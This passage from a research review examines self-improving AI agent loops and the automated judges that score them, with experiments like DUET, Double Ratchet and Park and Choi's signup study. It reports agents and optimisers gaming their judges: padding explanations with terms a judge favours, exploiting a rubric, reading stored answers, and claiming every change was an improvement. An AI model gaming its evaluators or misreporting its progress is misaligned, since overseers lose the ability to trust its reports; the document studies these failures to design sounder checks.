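Changing the judge also allows the search to correct a bias toward AI-written papers, which the anchor can't reveal because it contains none. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted 45% of the real human submissions, but 64% of the papers by the writer from the same search and 86% of those by the Red Queen writer.

When a new judge takes over, the Red Queen search therefore collects the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. From then on, reviewers compete on

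$$Q_P = \frac{p_+}{2} + \frac{p_-}{4} + \frac{r_P}{4},$$

where $p_+$ is the share of good real papers that the reviewer accepts, $p_-$ the share of bad real papers that it rejects, and $r_P$ the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither shortcut pays. The old judge does badly on the last part, since it had accepted every paper in the collection.

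The winning reviewer accepted 32% of the real submissions and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. It agreed with the real decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the reviewer selected before the change and 88% for the one from the fixed-judge search. With only 100 real submissions, the drop from 84% to 80% could be chance. Half of those submissions had been accepted in reality. Given the acceptance and agreement rates, the earlier reviewer must have accepted about 38 of those 50 and four of the others, and the new one about 31 and one. Agreement fell because the new reviewer rejected more of the papers that had been accepted, which outweighed its fewer mistakes on the rejected ones.

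Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict on AI and human work. Equal acceptance rates show equal strictness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody has checked that. The reviewer is still too lenient toward AI papers if they are worse on average, and too harsh if they are better. People could test whether the correction went far enough by grading a mixed set of human and AI papers without knowing which is which.

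### A grader that learns without an answer key

The Red Queen search needs trusted answers at every checkpoint. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve a judge with far less. Its system starts with a solver, which does the tasks, and a grader, which scores each attempt and writes a critique. Both run on Claude Opus 4.8, and in most of the experiments both start with empty prompts. The system changes only those prompts, not the models, tools or task environments.

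In each round, the solver attempts a batch of tasks and the grader assesses the results. An update agent then revises the grader's prompt in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds. Changing one at a time makes it easier to see what an edit did. The update agent reads the attempts, the critiques and the history of earlier changes, but no reference answers. The limit on how many edits it may make shrinks as the run goes on.

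DUET also chooses its practice tasks by how much their scores have been moving. Task $i$ gets the priority

$$u_i(t) = \mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\min\{t-1,\tau\})}{N_i}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average change in its score between consecutive attempts over the last $\tau$ rounds, $N_i$ is the number of such changes, and $c$ is 0.01. A task that always gets 0 or always gets 1 has a $\mu_i$ of zero and comes up only occasionally, through the second term. This is the same idea as discarding tasks that every variant passes or fails, applied round by round.

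The method uses labeled examples only in a validation set, to choose when to stop and which version of each prompt to keep. Gao and colleagues report similar results without the validation set, using runs of fixed length.

The researchers compared DUET with two other prompt optimizers, SkillOpt and GEPA, which kept the starting grader throughout. The benchmark's own evaluator scored the final solvers on held-out tasks. To test the graders, they collected pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and measured how often each grader preferred it. All figures are averages of three runs.

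| Benchmark | Starting solver | Best rival with fixed grader | DUET | Grader at start | DUET's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Office work in Excel (GDPval) | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| Spreadsheet edits | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 71.9% | 72.8% |

DUET's solver did best on all four benchmarks, although its lead on GDPval is smaller than the spread between runs. The grader improved clearly on two of the benchmarks and hardly at all on the other two. Gao and colleagues suggest that the pairs for customer service and spreadsheets were too easy to show progress, because one answer in each pair had failed.

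The solver's gains don't follow the grader's. On customer service, DUET gained nine points over the starting solver while its grader barely changed. The variations that the researchers ran on the financial questions point the same way:

| Version | Solver | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before any updates | 92.8 | 67.9% |
| Full DUET | 96.5 | 75.0% |
| Both prompts updated in every round | 95.4 | 70.1% |
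| Tasks in a fixed rotation | 95.9 | 62.7% |
| Deliberately harmful starting prompts | 95.8 | 68.8% |

When tasks came in a fixed rotation, the solver gained three points even though the grader ended up worse than it began. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the critiques and the update agent, which would help even if the grader were no better at telling good work from bad. However, an improving solver does seem to help the grader. When the researchers froze the solver and updated only the grader, the grader's agreement rose only from 67.9% to 68.8%, because a grader that keeps seeing the same mistakes has little to learn from them.

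DUET's grader was also about as useful for training as the benchmarks' own evaluators. When the researchers replaced it with those evaluators and updated only the solver, the four scores were 96.0, 86.1, 54.9 and 84.7. Training with DUET's grader gave better results on two benchmarks, worse results on GDPval and equal results on spreadsheets. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare any of this with human judgments, and the reference evaluator for the financial questions is also a language model.

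### Ten trusted examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a team wants a self-improving agent but has no reliable measure of success. Its system, Double Ratchet, builds a measure from small detectors instead of using one large judge. Each detector checks for a particular flaw in the output, and the system searches for the combination that works best. A person can read the measure and see what it penalizes. In a second loop, the agent creates, revises and retires its own skills, guided by the current measure.

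The measure has to agree with a reference set of only ten items. Under the Red Queen's cautious score, a judge that got all ten right would have a best-belief of 76%. A measure that picked at random between two options would match all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so a search through thousands of combinations would probably find one that matched by luck. To guard against this, Double Ratchet also rewards measures that fit the consensus on unlabeled outputs, and it checks the result against further trusted examples kept out of the search.

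Zhang and colleagues have no accurate measure to beat, so they ask how much of the possible improvement their learned measure recovers. They ran the same skill loop with the correct answers, or with the best available rubric where no correct answers existed, and compared the gains on held-out tasks. The learned measure produced 88% to 110% of that gain across writing code, turning questions into database queries, and writing reports. For example, if the correct answers raised a score from 50 to 60, the learned measure would raise it to between 58.8 and 61. By the same calculation, DUET's grader produced 63% to 157% of the gain from the benchmark's evaluator. Figures above 100% are probably mostly due to chance, though a detailed critique can also teach an agent more than a bare pass or fail.

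When the researchers removed the rules that tie the measure to its trusted examples, the measure collapsed into an uninformative detector. Removing the machinery that adds and retires detectors caused no such collapse, so the tie to trusted examples mattered more than the ability to change detectors.

The report-writing experiment also produced skills that exploited the rubric, and a separate judge outside the loop detected this. The researchers report that adding one detector fixed the problem. Afterwards, a judge that knew the task preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. The learned measure had missed the problem, which is a good reason to keep a judge that takes no part in the search.

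### How much outside help each design needs

The three systems change different things and rely on trusted answers to different degrees.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Role of trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The code and prompts of agents and judges, and which judge scores the search | The anchor, the promotion rule and the models | Decide every change of judge |
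| DUET | The prompts of solver and grader | Models, tools and task environments | Choose the final version and when to stop |
| Double Ratchet | The agent's skills and the detectors in the measure | Ten reference items and a second, unseen set | Guide the search for a measure, then audit it |

*VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a similar system, which writes its own checks for tool-using agents. The paper points out that this system, like the Red Queen Gödel Machine and the Lean agents with their changing test, still validates its evaluation against something external. VeriEvolve writes its checks without seeing the benchmark's own verifier, but then uses that verifier to decide which checks to admit.

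*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the Red Queen method works without such help. It adapted the method for agents that must improve during a single task with no labeled answers, so the judge could rely only on what it observed in the task. It compared the adapted method with a version of the Huxley-Gödel search that also had no labels and kept its judge fixed. The adapted method completed 33.7% of 600 office workflows, against 31.8% for the fixed-judge version, and scored 80.1% against 78.0% on 133 professional assignments from GDPval. On 97 banking conversations, both reached 41.2%.

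The two gains are about as large as the variation between the three runs of each method. Each search lasted only three rounds, which is too short for a judge to drift far, but in the full method the judge could drift over thousands of evaluations.

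## What happens when nothing outside the loop checks the judge?

The agent tends to get better at satisfying the judge, and the loop's own records can't show whether the work has improved. The harm depends largely on what the judge can observe. A judge that inspects the finished work can guide real improvement for a while, but it does much worse when success depends on something it can't observe, such as whether customers sign up.

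### A judge for the judge

A better judge lets a fixed test assess stronger agents, but only for a time. In their account of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues write that training a judge on trusted answers "just moves the problem one level higher", because a strong enough agent outgrows that judge too. Replacing the judge requires a way to tell which of two judges is better, which is itself a judgment and can be too crude for the judges being compared.

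The chain of checks has to end at something nobody checks, which is the anchor in the Red Queen search and the model's own judgment in a loop that grades itself.

An anchor keeps the judge from drifting but also limits what it can learn. Iacob and colleagues concede that a weak, noisy or biased anchor lets judges drift, and that a good one confines them to its own distinction between good and bad work. Suppose the anchor consists of conference decisions, and the conference's reviewers rarely run the code behind a paper. A judge that learns to catch faulty code will score almost no higher on the anchor, so the search won't favor it. An anchor can also saturate. Once a judge gets every item right, a better judge can't outscore it, however far the agents have advanced.

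Iacob and colleagues hope to get past this limit by adding other objectives and keeping the anchor as a guardrail. They first tried this with the collection of AI-written papers that corrected the reviewer's leniency. This weakens the guarantee. With a fixed anchor, only errors in the accuracy estimates can let a worse judge take over. When the collection changes too, the score can fall from one judge to the next by as much as $2\eta + \delta$, where $\eta$ is the largest error in the estimates and $\delta$ is the most that the new collection can change any judge's score. The collection carries a quarter of the weight, so $\delta$ can be as large as 0.25. Even with perfect estimates, a judge that scored 0.80 could be replaced by one that scores 0.55 under the new objective.

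Trusted answers can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one loop, a program that turned human reviewers' comments into labels marked some clauses as compliant when the comments described violations. When the agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge followed the faulty label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

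In another case the labels were fine, but the program that compared the judge's scores with them was faulty. An optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing scores that the program could read, so the program silently filled in a 3 out of 5 for every quality. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the labels than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the blank rubric. A person found the mistake during an audit.

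### Models that reward themselves

Without an outside check, a loop can make its own mistakes more common. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens when a model trains on its own judgments. In one common method, the model answers a question several times. The trainer then treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards every attempt that gave it.

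If the most frequent answer is right, every reward is right. If it is wrong, the share of attempts that get the wrong reward is

$$\rho = p_m + p_t,$$

where $p_m$ is the share that gave the most frequent answer and $p_t$ the share that gave the true one. Suppose six of ten attempts agree on a wrong answer and two are right. The six get a reward they don't deserve and the two miss one they do, so eight of the ten rewards are wrong. If the model is more confident in its mistake and gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten, with one correct attempt, all ten rewards are wrong. Training then makes the wrong answer more common still.

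Tan and colleagues trained a small language model on synthetic arithmetic problems and distorted its rewards in controlled ways. More reward errors slowed learning and lowered final performance, and beyond some point training collapsed. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding rewards from right ones. When they used actual self-rewarding methods, errors grew during training and increasingly were of the more damaging kind, rewarding wrong answers.

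Their remedy pools the answers of several different models. It did 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training on verified answers. But a panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges each approve 20% of bad work, a majority approves about 10% of it when their errors are independent and 20% when their errors are identical. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly concludes that outside signals restore the most independence and that juries restore some, depending on how diverse they are.

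### Customers that the judge could not see

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what difference it makes when success depends on something outside the agent's records. An agent had six rounds to edit a small website so that more visitors would sign up. A separate program simulated a fixed group of visitors and counted signups based on four features: a clear signup button, page size, number of steps and text length. The agent could not access this program, and the researchers confirmed this at the start of every run.

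After each round, the loop kept or undid the agent's change based on one of three checks. The first was the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the change and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt included an instruction to reject by default and a warning that decorative additions could bloat the page and put visitors off. The third check kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each check was used in three runs of six rounds, for a total of 18 changes per check. The site started at about 33 signups.

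| Check | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Signups at the peak | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that every change it made was an improvement, so its report could not be used to tell good changes from bad ones. In one run under the first check, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds as the agent removed steps and added a clear button. It then added customer quotes and a form field, and signups fell to 91, but the loop recorded six improvements in a row.

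The stronger model did only a little better than chance. Nine of its 18 changes chosen at random would include at least five of the eight helpful ones about a third of the time. The third check's perfect record is not evidence, because that check accepts a change only when signups rise. The experiment does show how much a capable judge got wrong without signup data.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task where it could check success directly. The page had to meet five stated requirements, such as exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report still achieved nothing. So the judge's mistakes on the first task came mainly from being unable to check success directly.

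Three more runs tested whether the signup count had helped by teaching the agent what worked. In these runs, the agent learned only whether the loop had kept its change. The site ended at an average of 110.0 signups, almost the same as when the agent saw the full numbers, so the benefit came mainly from rejecting bad changes.

The size of the gap depends on how the researchers built their simulated visitors. The simulation gave no weight to customer quotes and penalized large pages, so following ordinary marketing advice counted as an error. Other weights would have made the judge look better, and Park and Choi claim only that the gap exists and its direction. They note that, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help in large online experiments. The signup count also didn't distinguish verified from unverified signups, so it rewarded the agent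 for removing an email verification step. The judge had rejected that change because it would bring in unverified signups, and on a real website the judge might well have been right.

Park and Choi cite studies with mixed results on language-model judges. Gabor and colleagues (2025) found a judge very good at spotting reward hacking in code, where the evidence is in the program. Advani (2026) found that no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably caught agents that declared success after failing, even on tasks whose outcome a program could check.

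Park and Choi ran the experiment because of what they saw in a live web service that an agent loop ran for about six weeks. The loop judged its own rounds by whether they produced new analysis. It accepted all 57 rounds that it evaluated, while signups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. The loop detected the stagnation but counted that finding as new analysis. After the reward changed to real outcomes, checked by a separate program, the next rounds turned from analysis to releasing changes. This was one deployment without a comparison, so it can't establish the cause.

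### Learning the judge's vocabulary

Park and Choi's agent had no particular incentive to score well with its judge, but the optimiser in Wahi's loops kept whichever prompts scored best, and so found what raised the judge's scores. One judge, which decided whether an agent's explanation of a contract violation matched a human reviewer's, gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding violations. In early runs without a sealed test environment, agents also found stored answers and scored 100% on a suite where they scored 68.1% without that access.

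A team might respond by improving the judge, but this can go wrong in the same way. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories until it matched the reference score on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9%. If the 15 were among the 54, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because engineers had scored 15 of the directories and a model had scored the rest.

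Rewriting the rubric didn't help much either. Four revised versions matched between 42.6% and 46.3% of the scores, and the original had matched 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that constraining the order of the output works better than putting advice in a rubric. That may be true, but the best version matched only three more directories than the original, and each was run only once.

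Wahi's solution is to make the judge's verdict advisory. Mechanical checks can first block an edit regardless of that verdict, for example if the edit breaks the output format. A model called the Teacher then reviews the text of the edit. Finally, the loop applies the edit, reruns the test suite and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen. Over about 50 iterations, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed both the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

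The last check works only if the pass rate is accurate. It would have missed the copied vocabulary, because the pass rate came from the same judge that had wrongly accepted it. The Teacher is also a judge, so it needs checking too. An optimiser gets up to three attempts and keeps the Teacher's objections between them, so an edit accepted on the third try may, as Wahi admits, just be better at satisfying the Teacher.

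### Improving without a score

Lin and colleagues offer the best evidence that a loop can do without outside scores. Besides adapting the Red Queen method to tasks with no labeled answers, they built a method of their own, Verify by Doing, which changes both the agent that does a task and the evaluator that checks it. After two initial attempts, each round works like this:

1. The current agent and an edited version both attempt the task.
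2. The evaluator inspects the results with tools. For a budget spreadsheet, it might read the cells and recalculate the totals instead of checking that the right headings exist.
3. If there is also an edited evaluator, it inspects the same attempts. A fixed reviewer compares the two reports twice, once in each order, and the edited evaluator takes over only if it wins both times.
4. The method picks the best attempt so far, which may be an old one. It keeps the edited agent only if that agent's own new attempt clearly won.
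5. An editor uses the findings to propose changes to the agent, the evaluator or both.

In one task, the evaluator opened a contact list that the agents had reported as unavailable. That discovery became an instruction for the agent and a check for the evaluator to use the next time an agent said something was missing.

The table shows the share of tasks completed for office workflows and banking conversations, and the average rubric score for professional assignments. All results are averages over three runs.

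| Method | Office workflows | Banking conversations | Professional assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, fixed evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Adapted Red Queen method | 33.7% | 41.2% | 80.1% |
| Verify by Doing, no new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing, fixed evaluator | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
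| Search that sees the benchmark's scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

The benchmarks' own checks and rubrics graded the finished work, and the method had no access to those grades. A team without such an outside test could run the same loop, but it could not tell whether the changes had made the evaluator better or worse.

On office workflows, about 60% of the improvement over a single attempt came from picking the best of six. Inspecting the results mattered more than letting the evaluator change. The score fell by 2.7 points without new inspections. It fell by 1.6 points with a fixed evaluator, which is only about one standard error. But both drops appeared on all three benchmarks, so the evolving evaluator probably helps a little.

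These results fit with Park and Choi's. The evaluator in Verify by Doing gets no scores, but it can open the files and look at the saved state of the applications, so for many tasks it can find evidence of success. It can still misread that evidence, as in one finance task where it mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing result. The method also needs to repeat a task several times, which rules out irreversible actions.

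The regress stops here at the task request and the fixed reviewer. The loop has little time to drift because it runs for only three rounds and discards its changes before the next task. On office workflows, 77.6% of the accepted changes to the agent that made a measurable difference improved the work, and the rest made it worse. If that rate held in a loop that kept its changes, about 11 of every 50 such changes would do harm, and later edits would build on them.

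### What an outside check costs

A team that wants an outside check can use mechanical tests, human labels or results from real use.

| Source | Cost | What it covers | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical tests | Expensive to write, cheap to grade with | Only what the author thought to check | When users' tasks change, agents outgrow the test or answers leak |
| Human labels | Expert time for every item | Qualities that no program can check | When standards change or agents produce new kinds of work |
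| Results from real use | Slow, and users get the bad versions too | What the team records about actual users | Each result soon describes an old version and an earlier group of users |

Even when grading takes little computation, running the agent on the tests can take up nearly all of a loop's computation. In one of Wahi's loops, with 100 test cases, the models that diagnosed failures and wrote and reviewed edits used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million. Mechanical checks on the text of an edit use almost none, so it makes sense to run them before the tests.

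Checks within each row go out of date at very different speeds. A proof checker for mathematics doesn't go out of date, but SWE-Bench Pro lasted about eight months as a measure of leading coding models. Among human labels, Chatbot Arena votes suggest that preferences between two answers last longer than judgments of whether an answer is acceptable.

Real use covers things that nobody thought to test, but the signal is noisy. Suppose 10% of visitors sign up and an edit raises this to 11%. About 7,500 visitors would have to see each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. A loop that tried 100 edits would need roughly 750,000 visitors. With less traffic, a check that accepted any rise in signups would often keep the wrong version. Most teams would therefore have enough traffic to use real use only as an occasional check on their tests or judge.

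## How can one tell that a test has stopped measuring progress?

The clearest sign that a test has stopped measuring progress is that its scores no longer agree with independent ratings of the same work. Such ratings are expensive, so it makes sense to look first for signs in the self-improvement loop's records and its results on held-out tasks. Each sign points to a different cause and a different fix.

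| What a team sees | Most likely cause | What would confirm it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all versions pass the same tasks | Saturation | Harder tasks separate the versions | Harder tasks, or a score without a ceiling |
| The ranking of versions changes on a rerun | Noise | One unchanged version varies just as much | More tasks and more runs |
| Gains disappear on held-out tasks | Adaptation to the loop's own tasks | Fresh tasks of the same kind show the same loss | New tasks, less detailed feedback |
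| The score rises, but experts rank the outputs differently | A grader that rewards the wrong things | Experts rate old outputs as they did before | A new grader |
| Experts give lower ratings, but in the same order as the score | Rising expectations | Experts also mark down old outputs | A higher pass mark |

### Two rounds of ten outputs

The last two rows are easy to confuse because the score looks too generous in both. Suppose a judge scores ten reports from an early version of an agent and ten from a later one, and an expert rates the same reports without seeing the judge's scores. Both use a scale from 0 to 100, and the table sorts the reports in each round by the judge's score.

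| Report | Early: judge | Early: expert | Later: judge | Later: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 62 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 | 51 | 66 | 49 |
| 3 | 51 | 46 | 69 | 66 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 72 | 58 |
| 5 | 58 | 62 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 62 | 58 | 77 | 43 |
| 7 | 66 | 66 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 70 | 73 | 81 | 71 |
| 9 | 73 | 69 | 83 | 52 |
| 10 | 76 | 78 | 86 | 62 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 75 | 60 |

The judge's average rises by 15 points and the expert's stays at 60. Spearman's rank correlation between their two rankings is

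$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reports and $d_i$ is the difference between a report's two ranks. In the early round the squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 0.96. In the later round they add up to 130, and $\rho$ is 0.21.

If the judge had only added 15 points to every score, $\rho$ would still be 0.96. But in the later round, the expert gave the judge's three favorites an average score of about 62, barely above the average for all ten. The expert's own three favorites averaged about 72.

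Correlation can also fall when the outputs become more alike, because small errors are then enough to change their ranking. That could easily happen in a loop that keeps only its best versions. It does not explain the fall here, since the expert's ratings are spread about as widely in both rounds.

With only ten reports, the later correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.75. The fall from 0.96 is large enough to detect even so, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would reach two standard errors only with roughly 55 rated outputs in each round.

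*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing the grader with experts on a fixed sample of tasks, having each new version attempt them, and choosing the statistic before anyone sees the results. When the grader only passes or fails work, it suggests tracking two error rates instead. If experts find 40 defective outputs and 80 good ones, and the grader flags 32 of the defective and 12 of the good, it catches 80% of defects and wrongly rejects 15% of good work. The sample has to include work the grader accepted, or experts will never see the defects it missed.

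If the link weakens, the monograph advises finding the cause before changing the pass mark, because a higher mark selects even more strongly on a score that may be faulty. The cause may also lie with the experts, so it helps to mix some outputs they have already rated in with the new ones. The Duke researchers, for example, gave an unchanged idea a higher rating three weeks later. The monograph introduces an alarm that compares scores with whether merged code survives for 30 days, but it has been run only on replayed data, so how well it would work in practice is unknown.

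### When a rerun changes the answer

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods that let a web-browsing agent write notes after each task and use them later. Agent Workflow Memory saves routines from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank saves broader lessons from successes and failures. The agents worked through three benchmarks with 812, 910 and 267 tasks. Earlier studies had usually reported a single run with the tasks in one fixed order, but Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times and also shuffled the tasks of the two larger benchmarks in two ways.

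Even without notes, the agent's best run on 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, beat its worst by 4.4 points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. Notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 combinations of method and type of task. If notes made no difference, 17 or more increases would happen only about 3% of the time, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that because both methods were compared with the same plain-agent runs.

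An agent's notes can amplify small accidents. When a map site was slow to load, an agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a sphere. This sometimes gave the right answer, so the agent saved the trick in its notes. The earlier in a run it saved the trick, the more often it used it later.

With WebArena's 812 tasks in their default order, ReasoningBank's notes raised the agent's average score by 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With the tasks shuffled, the agent scored 4.5 points lower with the notes than without them. The default order runs from easy to hard. Without notes, the agent passed about 75% of the earliest tasks but under 40% after roughly the 150th. The order of the tasks was therefore a hidden part of the success criteria, and real users don't send their requests in order of difficulty.

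The test still had room to show improvement despite this flat result, since the plain agent solved about 55% of the tasks and people solve 78%. But the starting point was higher than before. ReasoningBank had earlier raised another model from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of these tasks, and the newer agent scored 55.3% on them with no notes.

Ye and colleagues traced part of the problem to advice in the notes that the agent could not follow, such as calling an API from a browser. Giving the note-writer the grading criteria, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, but the cause of the rest is unknown.

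### Do gains carry over to other tasks?

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by having nine models each rewrite the harness of another, fixed model for up to 20 rounds. The rewriting models could see results on 160 validation tasks but not on 448 held-out ones. The tasks covered web search, office work and general assistance.

On the held-out tasks, the starting harness scored 29.7, the best evolved harness, by GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3, and a set of harnesses built by people scored 47.5. Much of the gain therefore carried over. But all nine models scored higher on validation, where the score is an average of the best result so far in each round. Claude Opus 4.8, which led on validation, scored 51.4 there and 45.8 on the held-out tasks. Some of that gap is probably due to selecting versions that scored well by luck. Some may come from harmful late edits, because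 each run submitted its last version instead of its best.

The validation scores were too high, but they ranked the models well. Six of the nine models had the same rank on both lists, and the rank correlation was 0.95.

The agreement owes something to how Huang and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 different harnesses and calculated for each task $x$

$$Sens(x) = corr\left(\{m_h(x)\},\ \{Q_h^{(-x)}\}\right),$$

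where $m_h(x)$ is the score of harness $h$ on that task and $Q_h^{(-x)}$ its average on all the others. They dropped the 397 tasks where the result was zero or negative and preferred those where it was high. Any team with an archive of versions can do the same calculation on its own test. A task that better versions fail more often is probably faulty, or at least measures something else. Twelve harnesses are too few for a precise answer, though. A task unrelated to quality would show a correlation above 0.3 about one time in six.

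The overall score also doesn't show where the gains came from. On search tasks the best harness's score rose from 11.7 to 46.5, while on office tasks no model gained more than 3.3 points. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the small office gains may be noise.

### Better candidates than the loop selects

An average can also rise while one ability gets worse. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced EvoPathBench, which therefore follows one ability at a time. Its agents trade in markets based on real price records and generated data. The model stays fixed, and only the agent's memories and skills (written instructions it keeps for later) can change.

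The benchmark has 1,800 sequences of five learning episodes. Before the first episode and after each one, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent's memories and skills and test it on episodes the agent cannot learn from. Some sequences repeat one market pattern to test whether the agent learns it. Others move on to unrelated patterns to test whether it forgets the first, and others reverse a rule to test whether it notices.

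One method, SkillOpt, beat an agent that learned nothing by 0.763 on new episodes similar to those it had practised, but scored 0.273 below that agent when the researchers changed how the market information looked or which opponents took part. SkillBoost did best in both tests, with gains of 1.597 and 0.537. The researchers who ran the tests also developed SkillBoost, so a test by another group would be useful. No method reliably adapted when a rule reversed.

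The researchers also switched off the learned material during testing. SkillBoost's score fell by 1.238, while SkillOpt's hardly changed, so SkillOpt's gain on familiar episodes probably did not come from anything it had learned. SkillOpt lost ground slightly less often than the agent that learned nothing (20.8% of cases against 23.6%), but its losses were larger, averaging 12.7 in the worst tenth of cases against 7.5 for the other agent.

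In the most useful experiment for diagnosis, Lin and colleagues compared what a loop produced with what it kept by testing every candidate, including the rejected ones, on unseen episodes. When the loop proposed four candidates at a time instead of one, the best candidate's gain rose by 0.496, but the gap between the best candidate and the saved one widened by 0.163, so about a third of the extra potential was lost in selection. The saved skills did slightly better on familiar episodes (by 0.186) and much worse on changed ones (by 1.463).

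A stricter acceptance rule did not make the loop's evaluation of its candidates more accurate. Validation results agreed with the unseen ones 55.8% of the time under the stricter rule and 56.9% under the open rule. The stricter rule cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, mostly because it accepted fewer updates overall, and it missed improvements 16.5% of the time.

A team whose loop has stalled can use the same comparison. If some rejected candidates do clearly better on unseen tasks, the test is failing to measure progress. If none do, the search has probably stopped producing better candidates, and a new test won't help. The tasks have to be new to the loop each time, or the comparison becomes another round of selection.

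### Same success rate, different cost

Once a pass rate is near its maximum, token use can still show differences between agents. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) arranges 32 tasks on websites and local computers in sequences of five. In one kind of sequence, an agent does the same task three times and then two variants with different details, such as another file name. The table shows average token use on the 12 easy tasks.

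| Agent | Success rate | First attempt | Third attempt | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 95.0% | 199,000 | 64,000 | 140,000 |
| OpenClaw | 96.7% | 1,905,000 | 1,119,000 | 898,000 |
| Claude Code | 91.7% | 252,000 | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| Codex | 85.0% | 129,000 | 115,000 | 158,000 |
| Hermes | 65.0% | 356,000 | 227,000 | 299,000 |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw have almost the same success rate, but by the third attempt OpenClaw used nearly 18 times as many tokens, and on individual tasks it used up to 31.2 times as many. GenericAgent's token use fell by two-thirds over three attempts, an improvement that its pass rate could hardly have shown.

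Falling token use can also mislead, because an agent may have memorised the answer. The researchers found that OpenClaw had done so on some repeated tasks. When they followed a task with three unrelated ones and then a variant of the original, OpenClaw's median token use rose by 22.2%, while GenericAgent's fell by 29.2%. It therefore makes sense to measure token use on variants as well as exact repeats.

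Jiang and colleagues call OpenClaw's pattern "pseudo-evolution", since its token use on a typical task hardly changed. The label is a little harsh, because its average token use fell by 41% between the first and third attempts, which suggests large savings on a few tasks. The comparison between agents is also uneven, because three had a 15-minute time limit and Codex used a different model.

### A hidden test with room at the top

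RSI Bench, which Scale AI released on December 2, 2026, combines a hidden test with plenty of headroom. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. Each task gives an agent a working baseline and up to 12 hours of time on one advanced GPU, or the equivalent. The agent can run a validation script as often as it likes, but a hidden test decides its score:

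$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible} - \text{baseline}}$$

On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% has gained 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Over all 45 tasks, the best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, closed 24.9%. Because most of the gap remains, the test can still measure improvement.

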